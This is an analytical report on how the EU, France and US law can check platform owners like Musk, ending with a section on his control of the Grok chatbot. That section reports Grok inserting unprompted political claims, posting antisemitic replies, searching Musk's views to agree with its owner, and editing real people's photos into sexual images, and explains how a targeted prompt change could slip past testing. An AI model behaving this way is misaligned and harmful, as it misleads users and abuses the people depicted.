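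Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said the Commission had tried to extend its power to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This does not convincingly describe X, which has an Irish company in Dublin and reported about 95 million monthly users in the EU in April 2025. The department's more serious complaint is that the Commission ignored the principle that shareholders are normally not liable for what their companies do, and drew in Musk as a private individual and companies with no connection to X.

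The complaint about unconnected companies fits the Commission's first position better than its final one. The companies it fined were all in the direct chain of ownership above the Irish company. SpaceX and Neuralink were not liable, although the Commission might have counted their revenue under its approach to turnover. SpaceX, the largest of the companies that once had no connection to X, had also owned X for more than seven months when the department made this argument.

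The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens, and that it would defend the fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) noted that this was the Justice Department's second intervention in three months on behalf of a Musk company. The first was in July, when it asked to join a lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI data center. Musk attended a state dinner at the White House on the evening of the EU filing.

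Governments often apply to intervene in cases that affect their companies, but the Justice Department made its argument while the US government was using visa bans and trade threats against the DSA. The General Court's judges can ignore that pressure more easily than the Commission, which negotiates tariffs. The larger danger is that the Commission will move more slowly on its remaining X cases, and outsiders could not tell the delay from ordinary caution.

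The court does not appear to have held a hearing or ruled on any of the cases, or on the US application, by early December 2026.

### The French criminal investigation

France is conducting a criminal investigation into X, which could have more serious consequences for Musk than a fine. Paris prosecutors began looking into the company in January 2025 after complaints, including one from a member of parliament, that its algorithm was biased. They later widened the investigation to cover Grok's output, including Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, and searched X's Paris office in February 2026.

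The prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews that April, describing them as the platform's managers in fact and in law. Like the Commission, they looked beyond the company to the person they believed controlled it. But to convict Musk under French criminal law, they would generally have to prove what he personally did or knew, whereas the Commission only had to show that he had decisive influence over a company that broke the rules.

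Musk ignored the summons, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The article also said SpaceX had warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of regulatory inquiries into sexualized AI images. X has denied wrongdoing and called the investigation political.

The complaint about the algorithm bears most directly on an owner's control over how widely posts spread. French law makes it a crime to tamper with a data-processing system, an offense usually associated with hackers. Applying that law to a company that changes its own software would be a stretch, and X can argue that deciding how to rank posts is its business. Prosecutors would also need internal records showing who ordered a change and why, though unlike academic researchers, they can search an office for them.

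### Whether €120 million can change an owner's conduct

The fine is tiny compared with Musk's wealth. The Record estimated it at 0.0245 percent of his fortune of about $490 billion, but that figure divides euros by dollars without converting them. At Cook and Chan's dollar value of $137 million, the fine was about 0.028 percent of his fortune, equivalent to $140 for someone with $500,000. Caproasia put Musk's fortune at $1.1 trillion in June 2026, which lowers the equivalent to about $62.

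The fine is also small for the business. SpaceX's AI unit lost $6.4 billion in 2025, about 47 times as much, and Musk has kept funding it. The fine for the checkmark, about $51 million, may not have removed the profit. At $7.99 a month, it equals the payments of about 238,000 subscribers over the 27 months of the breach. If the badge's misleading meaning persuaded that many people to subscribe, the company earned the fine back, before costs. Those subscribers would be about one in 460 of the 109 million monthly users X had in the EU when the Commission issued its preliminary findings.

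Musk gave more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, nearly twice the fine. Someone who spends that much on political influence is unlikely to give up a politically useful post, or a boost to his own reach, to avoid a similar fine several years later.

Still, the Commission can impose more than fines, and X has changed its behavior a little under pressure. From May to September 2025, before the decision, X showed users in the European Economic Area a banner explaining the checkmark, which the Commission thought inadequate, mainly because each user saw it only once. After the fine, X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the advertising archive and researchers' access, which the Commission approved in July 2026. X submitted the plan while suing to annul the decision, which suggests it took the threat of further penalties seriously. The plan also had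 to provide for an independent audit, although researchers will learn more from whether X starts accepting their applications.

That threat comes from the daily payments the Commission can add if X misses a deadline. At the maximum rate, a company with a turnover of €2 billion would pay about €100 million a year. If all of SpaceX's turnover counts, X would pay at least about $500 million a year. Unlike a single fine, the total would grow for as long as Musk refused to comply.

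Daily payments would suit an owner who boosts his own posts, because the Commission could attach them to an order about how the recommender system treats his account. The Commission would first have to find a breach in its open case. If X stopped the boost as soon as the order arrived, Musk would pay nothing more for the months when the boost was active.

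## Limits on enforcement in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, and its government has taken X's side in the EU court cases. American officials and candidates who want to act against an owner's deepfake also face two legal obstacles. The First Amendment limits how far governments can restrict speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits whom people can sue over what appears online. Together they make it very hard for anyone outside X to force the company to label Musk's posts, though it remains free to label them itself.

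### What the First Amendment protects

Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so. Even deliberate lies can be protected speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

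Parody also has strong protection. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Court threw out damages awarded to the televangelist Jerry Falwell over a magazine's fake advertisement, in which he appeared to describe sex with his mother. Kohls's fake Harris ad is a similar parody. But the magazine printed a small disclaimer under its ad, and Musk left off Kohls's label when he shared the Harris ad.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) extended the protection to a platform's own choices. Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting certain posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis, but the majority wrote that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts is expressing itself, much as an editor does. A state cannot change that selection because it finds it politically unbalanced. This reasoning protects X's decision to leave Musk's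 post unlabeled, and probably any decision to show it to more people.

The justices did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. X's feed mostly works this way, because it ranks posts by how users are predicted to react. If X secretly raised the scores of Musk's posts, that would look more like an editor's choice, because someone would have decided whose views to promote. An American law against boosting the owner's posts would therefore target the part of the feed with the strongest claim to protection.

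A law that only required X to disclose such a boost would be easier to defend, though still difficult. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. Federal judges in those states now apply strict scrutiny even to rules that only require disclosure, if those rules compel noncommercial speech.

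### Section 230 and the owner's own words

Section 230 blocks a claim that meets three conditions, which X Corp. set out in its appeal brief: the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some content, and someone else supplied that content. Section 230 would not protect Musk from a defamation suit over his own words, because no one else supplied them. The plaintiff could also argue that X has no immunity for what its controlling owner writes, though X would answer that he posts as an ordinary user.

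However, much of what Musk posts is other people's work, and Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service as well as its provider. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court held that this makes people immune when they repost someone else's words online. On this reading, Musk could be liable for the words "This is amazing" and the emoji he posted with Kohls's video, but not for the video itself. He could also be liable for his own caption under the picture of Harris in a communist uniform, and for the picture if he generated it. An owner can therefore reduce his legal risk by sharing a fake that someone else made.

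### Defamation

To win a defamation suit, Harris would have had to prove that the video made a false statement of fact that damaged her reputation. As a public figure, she would also have had to show that Musk knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, a standard that dates from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Plaintiffs usually find this the hardest part to prove, but it may be the easiest with a deepfake, because anyone who knows that a voice is cloned also knows that the person never said the words.

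It would be harder to convince a court that a reasonable viewer would take the words as fact. Few viewers would believe that Harris had called herself a diversity hire in her own campaign ad. A video of a candidate promising to halve pensions would make a better case, because the promise is plausible and specific. Even then, the candidate would probably wait years for a judgment, and the most likely remedy would be money, which matters little to Musk.

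Trump has more protection than Musk. Nobody can sue a president for damages over his official acts, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court said most of a president's public communications are likely official, though perhaps not when he speaks as a candidate or party leader. Trump posted the fake Schumer audio during a budget dispute, so he could plausibly call it official. Nekima Levy Armstrong would have trouble suing the government over her altered photograph, because the federal law that lets people sue it for wrongdoing excludes libel.

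### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to Musk's repost by saying the video should be illegal, and on 17 September 2024 he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued minutes later, according to their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

One of the laws, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election media that users reported. If a platform failed to do so, the people depicted or state officials could go to court. This would have been a check on an owner's power, because a judge could have ordered X to label Musk's post.

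X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged the law, and on 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it. He reasoned that removing a post is a publisher's job and that labeling a post is similar to editing it. California argued that the law left platforms no discretion and so did not treat them as publishers. X replied that Congress had meant to prevent states from taking that discretion away. The judge also accepted that compliance would be nearly impossible, because the law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections and platforms could not know what each had or had not said.

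The parties agreed that the posts at issue came from other people, so the judge did not have to consider a post by X's owner. A law limited to what a platform's controlling owner writes or makes would be more likely to survive a Section 230 challenge. A platform would also find it much easier to ask its owner whether a video was fake than to check 866 candidates. But X would call such a law an attack on one man, and the law would still have to survive strict scrutiny.

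The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed deceptive media. Almost anyone who received such media could sue, even over a repost, so a Californian who saw Musk's post could have sued him if the law had existed in July 2024. Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert, challenged the law. Mendez found it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

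He objected that the law punished only fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, so a fake that made Trump look heroic would have been lawful. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the robocalls in a fake Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote. But he thought less restrictive measures were available, including defamation suits and public education.

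Mendez also named Community Notes and Grok, which the plaintiffs' expert had described as working, scalable alternatives. This is the weakest part of the ruling when a platform's owner is the one posting, because Musk's companies run both tools and no note appeared on the post that led to the law. California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counter them, but Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail. A state defending a similar law today could point out how rarely notes appeared on false claims during the 2026 midterms.

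Satirists could avoid liability under AB 2839 by adding a disclaimer, but at the required size it would often have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, and according to Kohls's lawyers he relied partly on the state's inability to say whether the Harris video broke it. He agreed with the critics that such videos can fool people, finding that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing.

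California appealed in September 2025, and the briefs address only AB 2655. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) asks the Ninth Circuit to strike down the law under the First Amendment as well, arguing that it discriminates by viewpoint and compels speech. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. For now, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers, and an injunction protects the plaintiffs from AB 2839.

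### Minnesota's law

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election without the consent of the person it depicts and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes while the case continued. It held that Franson had waited too long because she asked for an injunction 16 months after the law passed (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). It also held that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*, 2026). The lower court had reasoned that his labeled parodies were not realistic enough to count as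 deepfakes. The full appeals court later declined to rehear the case (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

Judges in both states considered the same kind of satire, but the label mattered much more in Minnesota. The Minnesota reasoning is awkward for Musk, who reposted the video without the label.

X sued Minnesota separately in 2025, arguing that the law is vague, restricts political speech and violates the editorial rights that *Moody* recognized, according to the aiforlawyers newsletter's *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. Judge Laura Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold pending Kohls's appeal to the Eighth Circuit but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explained.

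The judge rejected X's Section 230 claim on 2 December 2025 because the company had not shown that it was likely to break Minnesota's deepfake law. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, nothing suggested that X spread deepfakes with "the specific intent to injure a candidate", and its lawyer admitted this. The judge described X as "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes.

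That description fits the company much better than it fits Musk. He endorsed Trump 13 days before sharing the Harris video and went on to spend heavily on the election, so a prosecutor could make a good case that he meant to influence the result. It is less clear whether he shared the video within the period the law covers. He did so 102 days before the election, outside the original 90-day limit. FindLaw describes the current period as starting 90 days before a party's nominating convention, which would include his post because the Democrats' national convention opened 24 days later.

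Minnesota's law probably comes closest of any in the United States to reaching an owner who posts a deepfake himself. The state's attorney general is elected, so neither Musk nor the president can fire him. But he would have to prosecute someone who lives in another state, and Musk would raise the First Amendment claim from X's case, which no court appears to have decided.

Courts have also limited other states' laws. In September 2026, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its law on AI in campaign ads against one former legislator and his political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The law required only a disclaimer on negative ads, but the judge thought it was likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*).

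Even a narrower law might not survive a legal challenge. Mendez suggested that a state could restrict false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. But in August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted a conservative group from a separate Minnesota law on election misinformation. The law still applies to everyone else, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026).

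### The federal agencies

Three federal commissions have some power over deceptive media, and each has a gap where an owner's political post would fall.

| Agency | What it can act on | What it has done about synthetic media | Why an owner's post usually escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Candidates and their agents who pose as a rival's campaign | Declined to write AI rules in September 2024, but said the existing ban applies to any technology | The owner may be neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent |
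| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Phone calls and broadcasting | Ruled that robocalls with AI voices need the recipient's consent, and fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million | It does not regulate posts on social media |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive commercial practices | Banned the impersonation of businesses and government agencies in 2024 | A political post is not normally a commercial practice |

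The FEC's rule comes closest to covering the Harris video, because Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding, but neither he nor Musk was a candidate. Trump was a candidate when he posted the fake Taylor Swift endorsement, but he wasn't posing as another campaign.

The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation. It lost that quorum in the spring of 2025, after Trump removed one commissioner and others left without being replaced. A president can therefore prevent new investigations by leaving enough seats vacant.

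The FTC has the most promising route. X promises to apply its rules to everyone, so if it secretly exempted its owner, the FTC could argue that X was deceiving its customers. The FTC has already shown interest in how platforms enforce their terms. In February 2025 it invited complaints about "tech censorship" from people whom platforms had restricted, but it was looking for wrongly suppressed posts rather than cases where a platform had failed to enforce its rules against its owner.

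### The president's power to remove commissioners

In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the FTC. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will.

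The decision overruled a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The majority counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power, and the FTC does all three. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

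The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the FCC among the agencies the ruling would disrupt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

There is a reasonable democratic argument for the ruling. Commissioners can fine companies and write binding rules, and voters can hold a president responsible for what they do only if he controls the commissioners. Under the old system, too, the president chose the chair and his party normally held the majority. But members of the other party could object in public, and the majority could defy the president, without losing their jobs.

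The argument depends on the president having no personal stake in what the agency investigates, but Trump's family trust is the largest shareholder in the company that owns Truth Social. The commissioners know this and know he can fire them, so he doesn't need to order them to leave the company alone. X's moderators are in a similar position with Musk.

Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners for some decisions, so that at least one member of the minority party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service lists this option but warns that it might slow an agency or stop it from acting. The FEC already needs votes from both parties when all its seats are full, and it often deadlocks. A supermajority rule would also do more to stop an agency from harassing the president's critics than to make it investigate his own company.

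### The Take It Down Act

This conflict of interest could arise under the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces this duty.

Suppose someone posts a sexual deepfake of a senator on Truth Social, and the company ignores her request to remove it. The Act gives her no right to sue the platform. She would have to complain to the FTC, whose commissioners would decide whether to act against the president's family company. The Justice Department could prosecute the person who posted it, but the attorney general also serves at the president's pleasure. Nothing suggests that Truth Social has refused such a request or that Trump has interfered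 in a case.

The opposite danger is that the FTC enforces the Act harshly against platforms that host the president's critics. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but civil liberties groups had already warned that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid trouble with the FTC.

The Act does not cover political deepfakes. The fake Harris ad, the sombrero video and the altered arrest photograph contain no intimate images, so their subjects could not have used it. Lawmakers find sexual deepfakes much easier to regulate. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools passed this year with 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). In September, a judge refused to suspend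 the ban, partly because Musk's xAI had sued only days before it took effect.

### Voters, users and advertisers as the check

Many Americans would say that the law should be weak here, and that owners should answer to the public for their political speech. The officials who decide which political videos are deceptive are usually politicians themselves. Newsom condemned a video that mocked Harris, a fellow Democrat, and then signed a law that he said would ban it. A Republican governor could use the same power against a parody of Trump. Voters could watch the Harris video, read the coverage and decide for themselves. People who dislike how Musk runs X can leave, and advertisers can spend their money elsewhere.

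Many people have left X. Its monthly users in the EU fell by about 13 percent between mid-2024 and April 2025, and Bluesky, a rival service, grew from about 13 million accounts to about 26 million in the two months after the 2024 election. But most people stay, because leaving means losing contact with others who stay. The departures also make the remaining audience friendlier to Musk. Community Notes becomes less effective when one side leaves, because a note needs support from both sides.

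Twitter did reverse a decision after the broadcaster NPR left the platform. In April 2023 it had unfairly labeled NPR "state-affiliated", a term it had used for Russian and Chinese state media. NPR stopped posting, and other public broadcasters followed. The pressure led Twitter to drop the label just over a week after NPR left, but Twitter also removed the labels from the Russian and Chinese outlets, where they were useful.

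Advertisers had more leverage at first. In November 2023 IBM, Apple, Disney and others stopped advertising on X, some of them after Musk had endorsed an antisemitic post. He told advertisers who tried to pressure him to "go fuck yourself", but he also called his endorsement one of the most foolish posts he had written. X later sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two large advertising companies to merge on condition that the merged firm did not coordinate with others to avoid media outlets because of their politics. This condition limited one of the few pressures that had visibly affected Musk, although it is neutral on paper and antitrust law has good reasons to forbid collusion.

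Voters and advertisers also depend on outsiders to learn what happens on X, and X has sued some of those outsiders. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that Ninth Circuit judges were skeptical when X tried to revive claims against two nonprofits that had collected posts to study hate speech. One judge doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information. X may well lose, but years of litigation are expensive for a small research group even if it wins.

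The strongest evidence that the public can punish Musk is the sales lost by his car company, Tesla. Gillingham, Kotchen and their colleagues at Yale estimated in 2025 that, without his politics, Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025. Wisconsin voters also rejected a state supreme court candidate whom Musk and groups linked to him had spent about $20 million to support. In spring 2025, as Tesla's profits fell, he reduced his work for the government and said he would spend much less on politics.

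Pressure can change what Musk does, but it has not changed how he uses X, where he was still promoting false election claims in the autumn of 2026. He can ignore the loss of users and advertisers because he controls SpaceX, which can cover X's losses with money from its other businesses.

Advertisers and users have even less power over Truth Social. Trump Media's revenue in 2024 was under $4 million, so an advertising boycott would barely matter, and most users joined because they like Trump. Voters cannot remove him at the next election because the Constitution bars him from a third term, but they can elect a Congress that subpoenas the company's records and questions the FTC's commissioners about how they have treated the company.

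## Grok: when the owner also controls the AI system

Grok is a chatbot that xAI launched in November 2023. Many X users now ask it to check posts. It replies publicly from its own account when someone tags it and privately in a tab on X, and it also has a separate website and app. It also labels posts for X's feed ranking.

Musk controls Grok in practice, as he does X, because his company xAI runs it and sets its instructions. This gives him a second way to influence what people on X believe, and it leaves less evidence than posting a fake under his own name. A change to how Grok answers doesn't show who made it, and each user sees only their own conversation.

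### Four ways to change a chatbot's answers

An operator can intervene at every stage of producing an AI system's answer. When a user asks Grok whether a candidate took a bribe, the software sends the model its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's message, followed by the question. It may also search the web and X and add what it finds. The model then writes an answer, drawing on patterns it learned in training. Separate filters can block the question or the answer.

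| Lever | How the operator uses it | Time needed | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses the text the model learns from and rewards the answers it prefers | Weeks or months | Only changes in how the model behaves |
| System prompt | Adds or deletes an instruction | Minutes | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it |
| Search sources | Excludes some sources or ranks others higher | Minutes | The sources Grok cites and some of its searches |
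| Content filters | Sets which requests and answers the software blocks | Minutes to days | Refusals, but not the rules behind them |

An owner's influence is hardest to detect when it comes through training, because the effects are spread across billions of numbers inside the model. In June 2025 Musk said he would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. Outsiders can't tell how far xAI has done this. A model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it, so finding one doesn't show that the owner asked for it.

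The system prompt is cruder, but one employee can change it in a few minutes. Most of Grok's known political scandals began there.

### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI and had made the change without asking. He said xAI reversed the change as soon as users complained and that Musk was not involved.

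That explanation is plausible, and no public evidence contradicts it. But an employee can know which sources his employer dislikes without being given an order, just as X's moderators can know to leave Musk's posts alone.

On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about violence against white people in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about baseball. xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. IT-Online quoted xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. xAI did not name the person responsible.

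The evidence does not show who ordered the change. Musk was born in South Africa and had made claims similar to Grok's, which gives him an obvious motive. But the change was so clumsy that it embarrassed him within hours, and someone trying to persuade people would not have brought up South Africa in a discussion of baseball.

Around this time, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

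xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It would also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the May change had got around a review process that already existed. Even if Musk knew nothing about either change, xAI had twice in three months failed to control one of its most sensitive files.

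### July 2025

That June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", said Grok was parroting the traditional media, and added that he was working on it. In early July, xAI added instructions to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate.

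On 8 July Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Four days later it apologized and gave a different cause, saying an update had reactivated old code that for 16 hours made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The code included instructions to match the tone of the post and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

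The explanation accounts for some of the replies, since a chatbot told to match the tone of extremists will sound extremist. But the historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one widely shared example Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread. Musk plainly wanted a less politically correct chatbot, but nothing public suggests that he wanted these posts, which badly harmed xAI.

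xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's views before answering. They could see this because Grok displayed some of its searches. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the behavior, found no instruction in the prompt that would explain it. He suspected that the model had worked out that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

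xAI gave much the same explanation. When a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company. xAI then instructed it to base its answers on independent analysis instead.

If that explanation is right, Grok 4 deferred to its owner without anyone telling it to. A rule that only barred the owner from giving orders would not have prevented this, but testing the model on questions where Musk's views are well known would have revealed it.

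### What the published prompts revealed

xAI deserves some credit for publishing its prompts. techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* found in May 2025 that only xAI and Anthropic, among the major AI companies it checked, had made theirs public. The files showed that xAI had told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". In July they let outsiders see the instruction about politically incorrect claims within days, and compare Grok's answers before and after it.

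The published prompt files did not show who had written an instruction or why, and they did not cover training or filters. They also did not explain Grok's searches for Musk's views, because no instruction had caused them. xAI blamed the July posts on a fault in other code, which a reader of the prompt would probably not have found. Outsiders cannot confirm that Grok is using the published prompt, or that X is using its published ranking code.

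| Episode | xAI's explanation | Evidence about Musk's role |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore critical sources, February 2025 | A new employee acted alone | The change protected him, but Babuschkin denied that he was involved |
| Insertions about South Africa, May 2025 | An unnamed person made an unauthorized change | The claims matched his own views, but no order has surfaced |
| Shift in political answers, summer 2025 | xAI published the new instructions | He publicly promised to change particular answers |
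| Antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | Old code made Grok copy extremist posts | He wanted a less cautious chatbot, but nothing suggests he wanted these posts |
| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | The model tried to agree with the company | Nobody found an instruction to do it |

Of the five episodes, only the shift in Grok's political answers has strong evidence that Musk made the choice himself. It is also the least scandalous and the most relevant to elections, because a moderate slant can last for years without forcing a public apology.

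### How far Grok's political answers moved

The New York Times analyzed thousands of Grok's answers and described a direct example of Musk's influence. On 10 July 2025 Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a regular theme of Musk's.

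By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk could change an answer overnight if he disliked it, but the instructions were an imprecise way to give the model consistent politics.

Other measurements suggest that Grok did not start out leaning right. In a survey that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall reported in May 2025, more than 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of answers from 24 models. They saw xAI's models as leaning left, more so than those of any other company except OpenAI. Musk could fairly say that he was correcting a bias, but he chose the corrections himself and treated answers he disagreed with as errors.

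In November 2025 Anthropic, a competitor with no incentive to favor xAI, tested whether models helped equally well with requests from opposing political sides. It rated Grok 4 even-handed in 96 percent of cases, slightly above Anthropic's own models. However, a model can pass a test like this and still give a slanted answer about one candidate.

A small probability calculation shows how easily a test can miss a targeted instruction. Suppose an operator adds one that affects only one political question in 200. A test with 30 randomly chosen questions misses it with probability

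(1 − 1/200)³⁰ ≈ 0.86

A tester would need to ask about 600 questions to have a 95 percent chance of asking at least one affected question, and would still have to recognize the slant. An operator could also switch the instruction on for the last week of a campaign, after the testers had published their results.

### The image-editing scandal

Grok's most harmful failure involved image editing rather than its opinions. In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people into sexualized images without their consent and post the results publicly. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, by the technology law scholar Vergnolle (2026), cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center has been in a legal dispute with X.

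Normally the company that makes an image tool and the platform that carries the images are separate, so each can stop some of what the other lets through. With Grok, one corporate group controlled the model, its filters, the account that published the images, the feed that spread them and the staff who should have removed them, so nobody else in that chain could act if the group's management did not want to.

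X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same penalties as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Holding users responsible is reasonable, since they made the requests, but the warning did not explain why Grok had complied. As criticism grew, X admitted to "lapses in safeguards". By 14 January 2026 it had announced limits on how Grok's public account could edit images of real people, but no change to the chatbot or the model behind it, according to the legal scholar Yaşar (2026) in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*.

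Vergnolle argues that xAI removed adequate safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, whereas the word "lapses" suggests that they existed and briefly failed. Part of Vergnolle's argument is well supported, since xAI openly marketed a "spicy" mode for sexual content and so deliberately allowed more than its main competitors did. A lawsuit also accuses the company of failing to adopt industry-standard safeguards, but a court would still have to test that claim. Allowing sexual images of fictional adults is a separate decision from allowing edits of real people's photographs, and the public evidence does not establish that Musk personally approved the second.

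xAI also had very few people working on the problem. The Washington Post reported in February 2026, from internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate puts Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year. If both figures are right, each member of the team was responsible for between 28 million and 42 million users:

83.5 million ÷ 3 ≈ 28 million
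83.5 million ÷ 2 ≈ 42 million

The ratio may make the neglect look worse than it was, since X's own moderators could also remove images and good filters take few people to run. But a team that small could hardly have tested each new feature before release, investigated abuse and argued with product managers who wanted to launch.

### What X's risk reports left out

The DSA's risk assessments were supposed to identify this kind of danger in advance. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok.

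X submitted the first of those reports in 2023, and it covered a period before Grok launched that year, so the omission is not a fault. The omissions in the other two are much harder to excuse. The third report, which X (2025) published in August, covers July 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, Grok was a prominent part of the service, and the February and May prompt scandals had already happened. The antisemitic posts came eight days after the period ended, weeks before X published the report.

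X knew that AI tools could cause the harm that followed. It wrote that the "general uptake" of generative AI had made the creation of illegal content more likely, and that "a few incidents" on and off the platform had shown the danger of gender-based abuse. But it treated AI images as something users make elsewhere and bring to X. Four months before the scandal, it rated the remaining risk from child sexual abuse material as low. X also acknowledged that it had "no proactive enforcement" on intimate images shared without consent, but still rated the wider risk of gender-based violence as only medium.

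X's method helped produce these ratings. X estimated how likely a harm was partly from the number of posts it had removed and accounts it had suspended, and used user reports to judge how many people the harm reached. It then multiplied the resulting risk score by a score for the strength of its controls. A company that does not look for a kind of abuse will remove less of it, and can then treat the low number as evidence of low risk. The method also relies on past data, so it is of little use for assessing a new image tool that nobody has abused yet.

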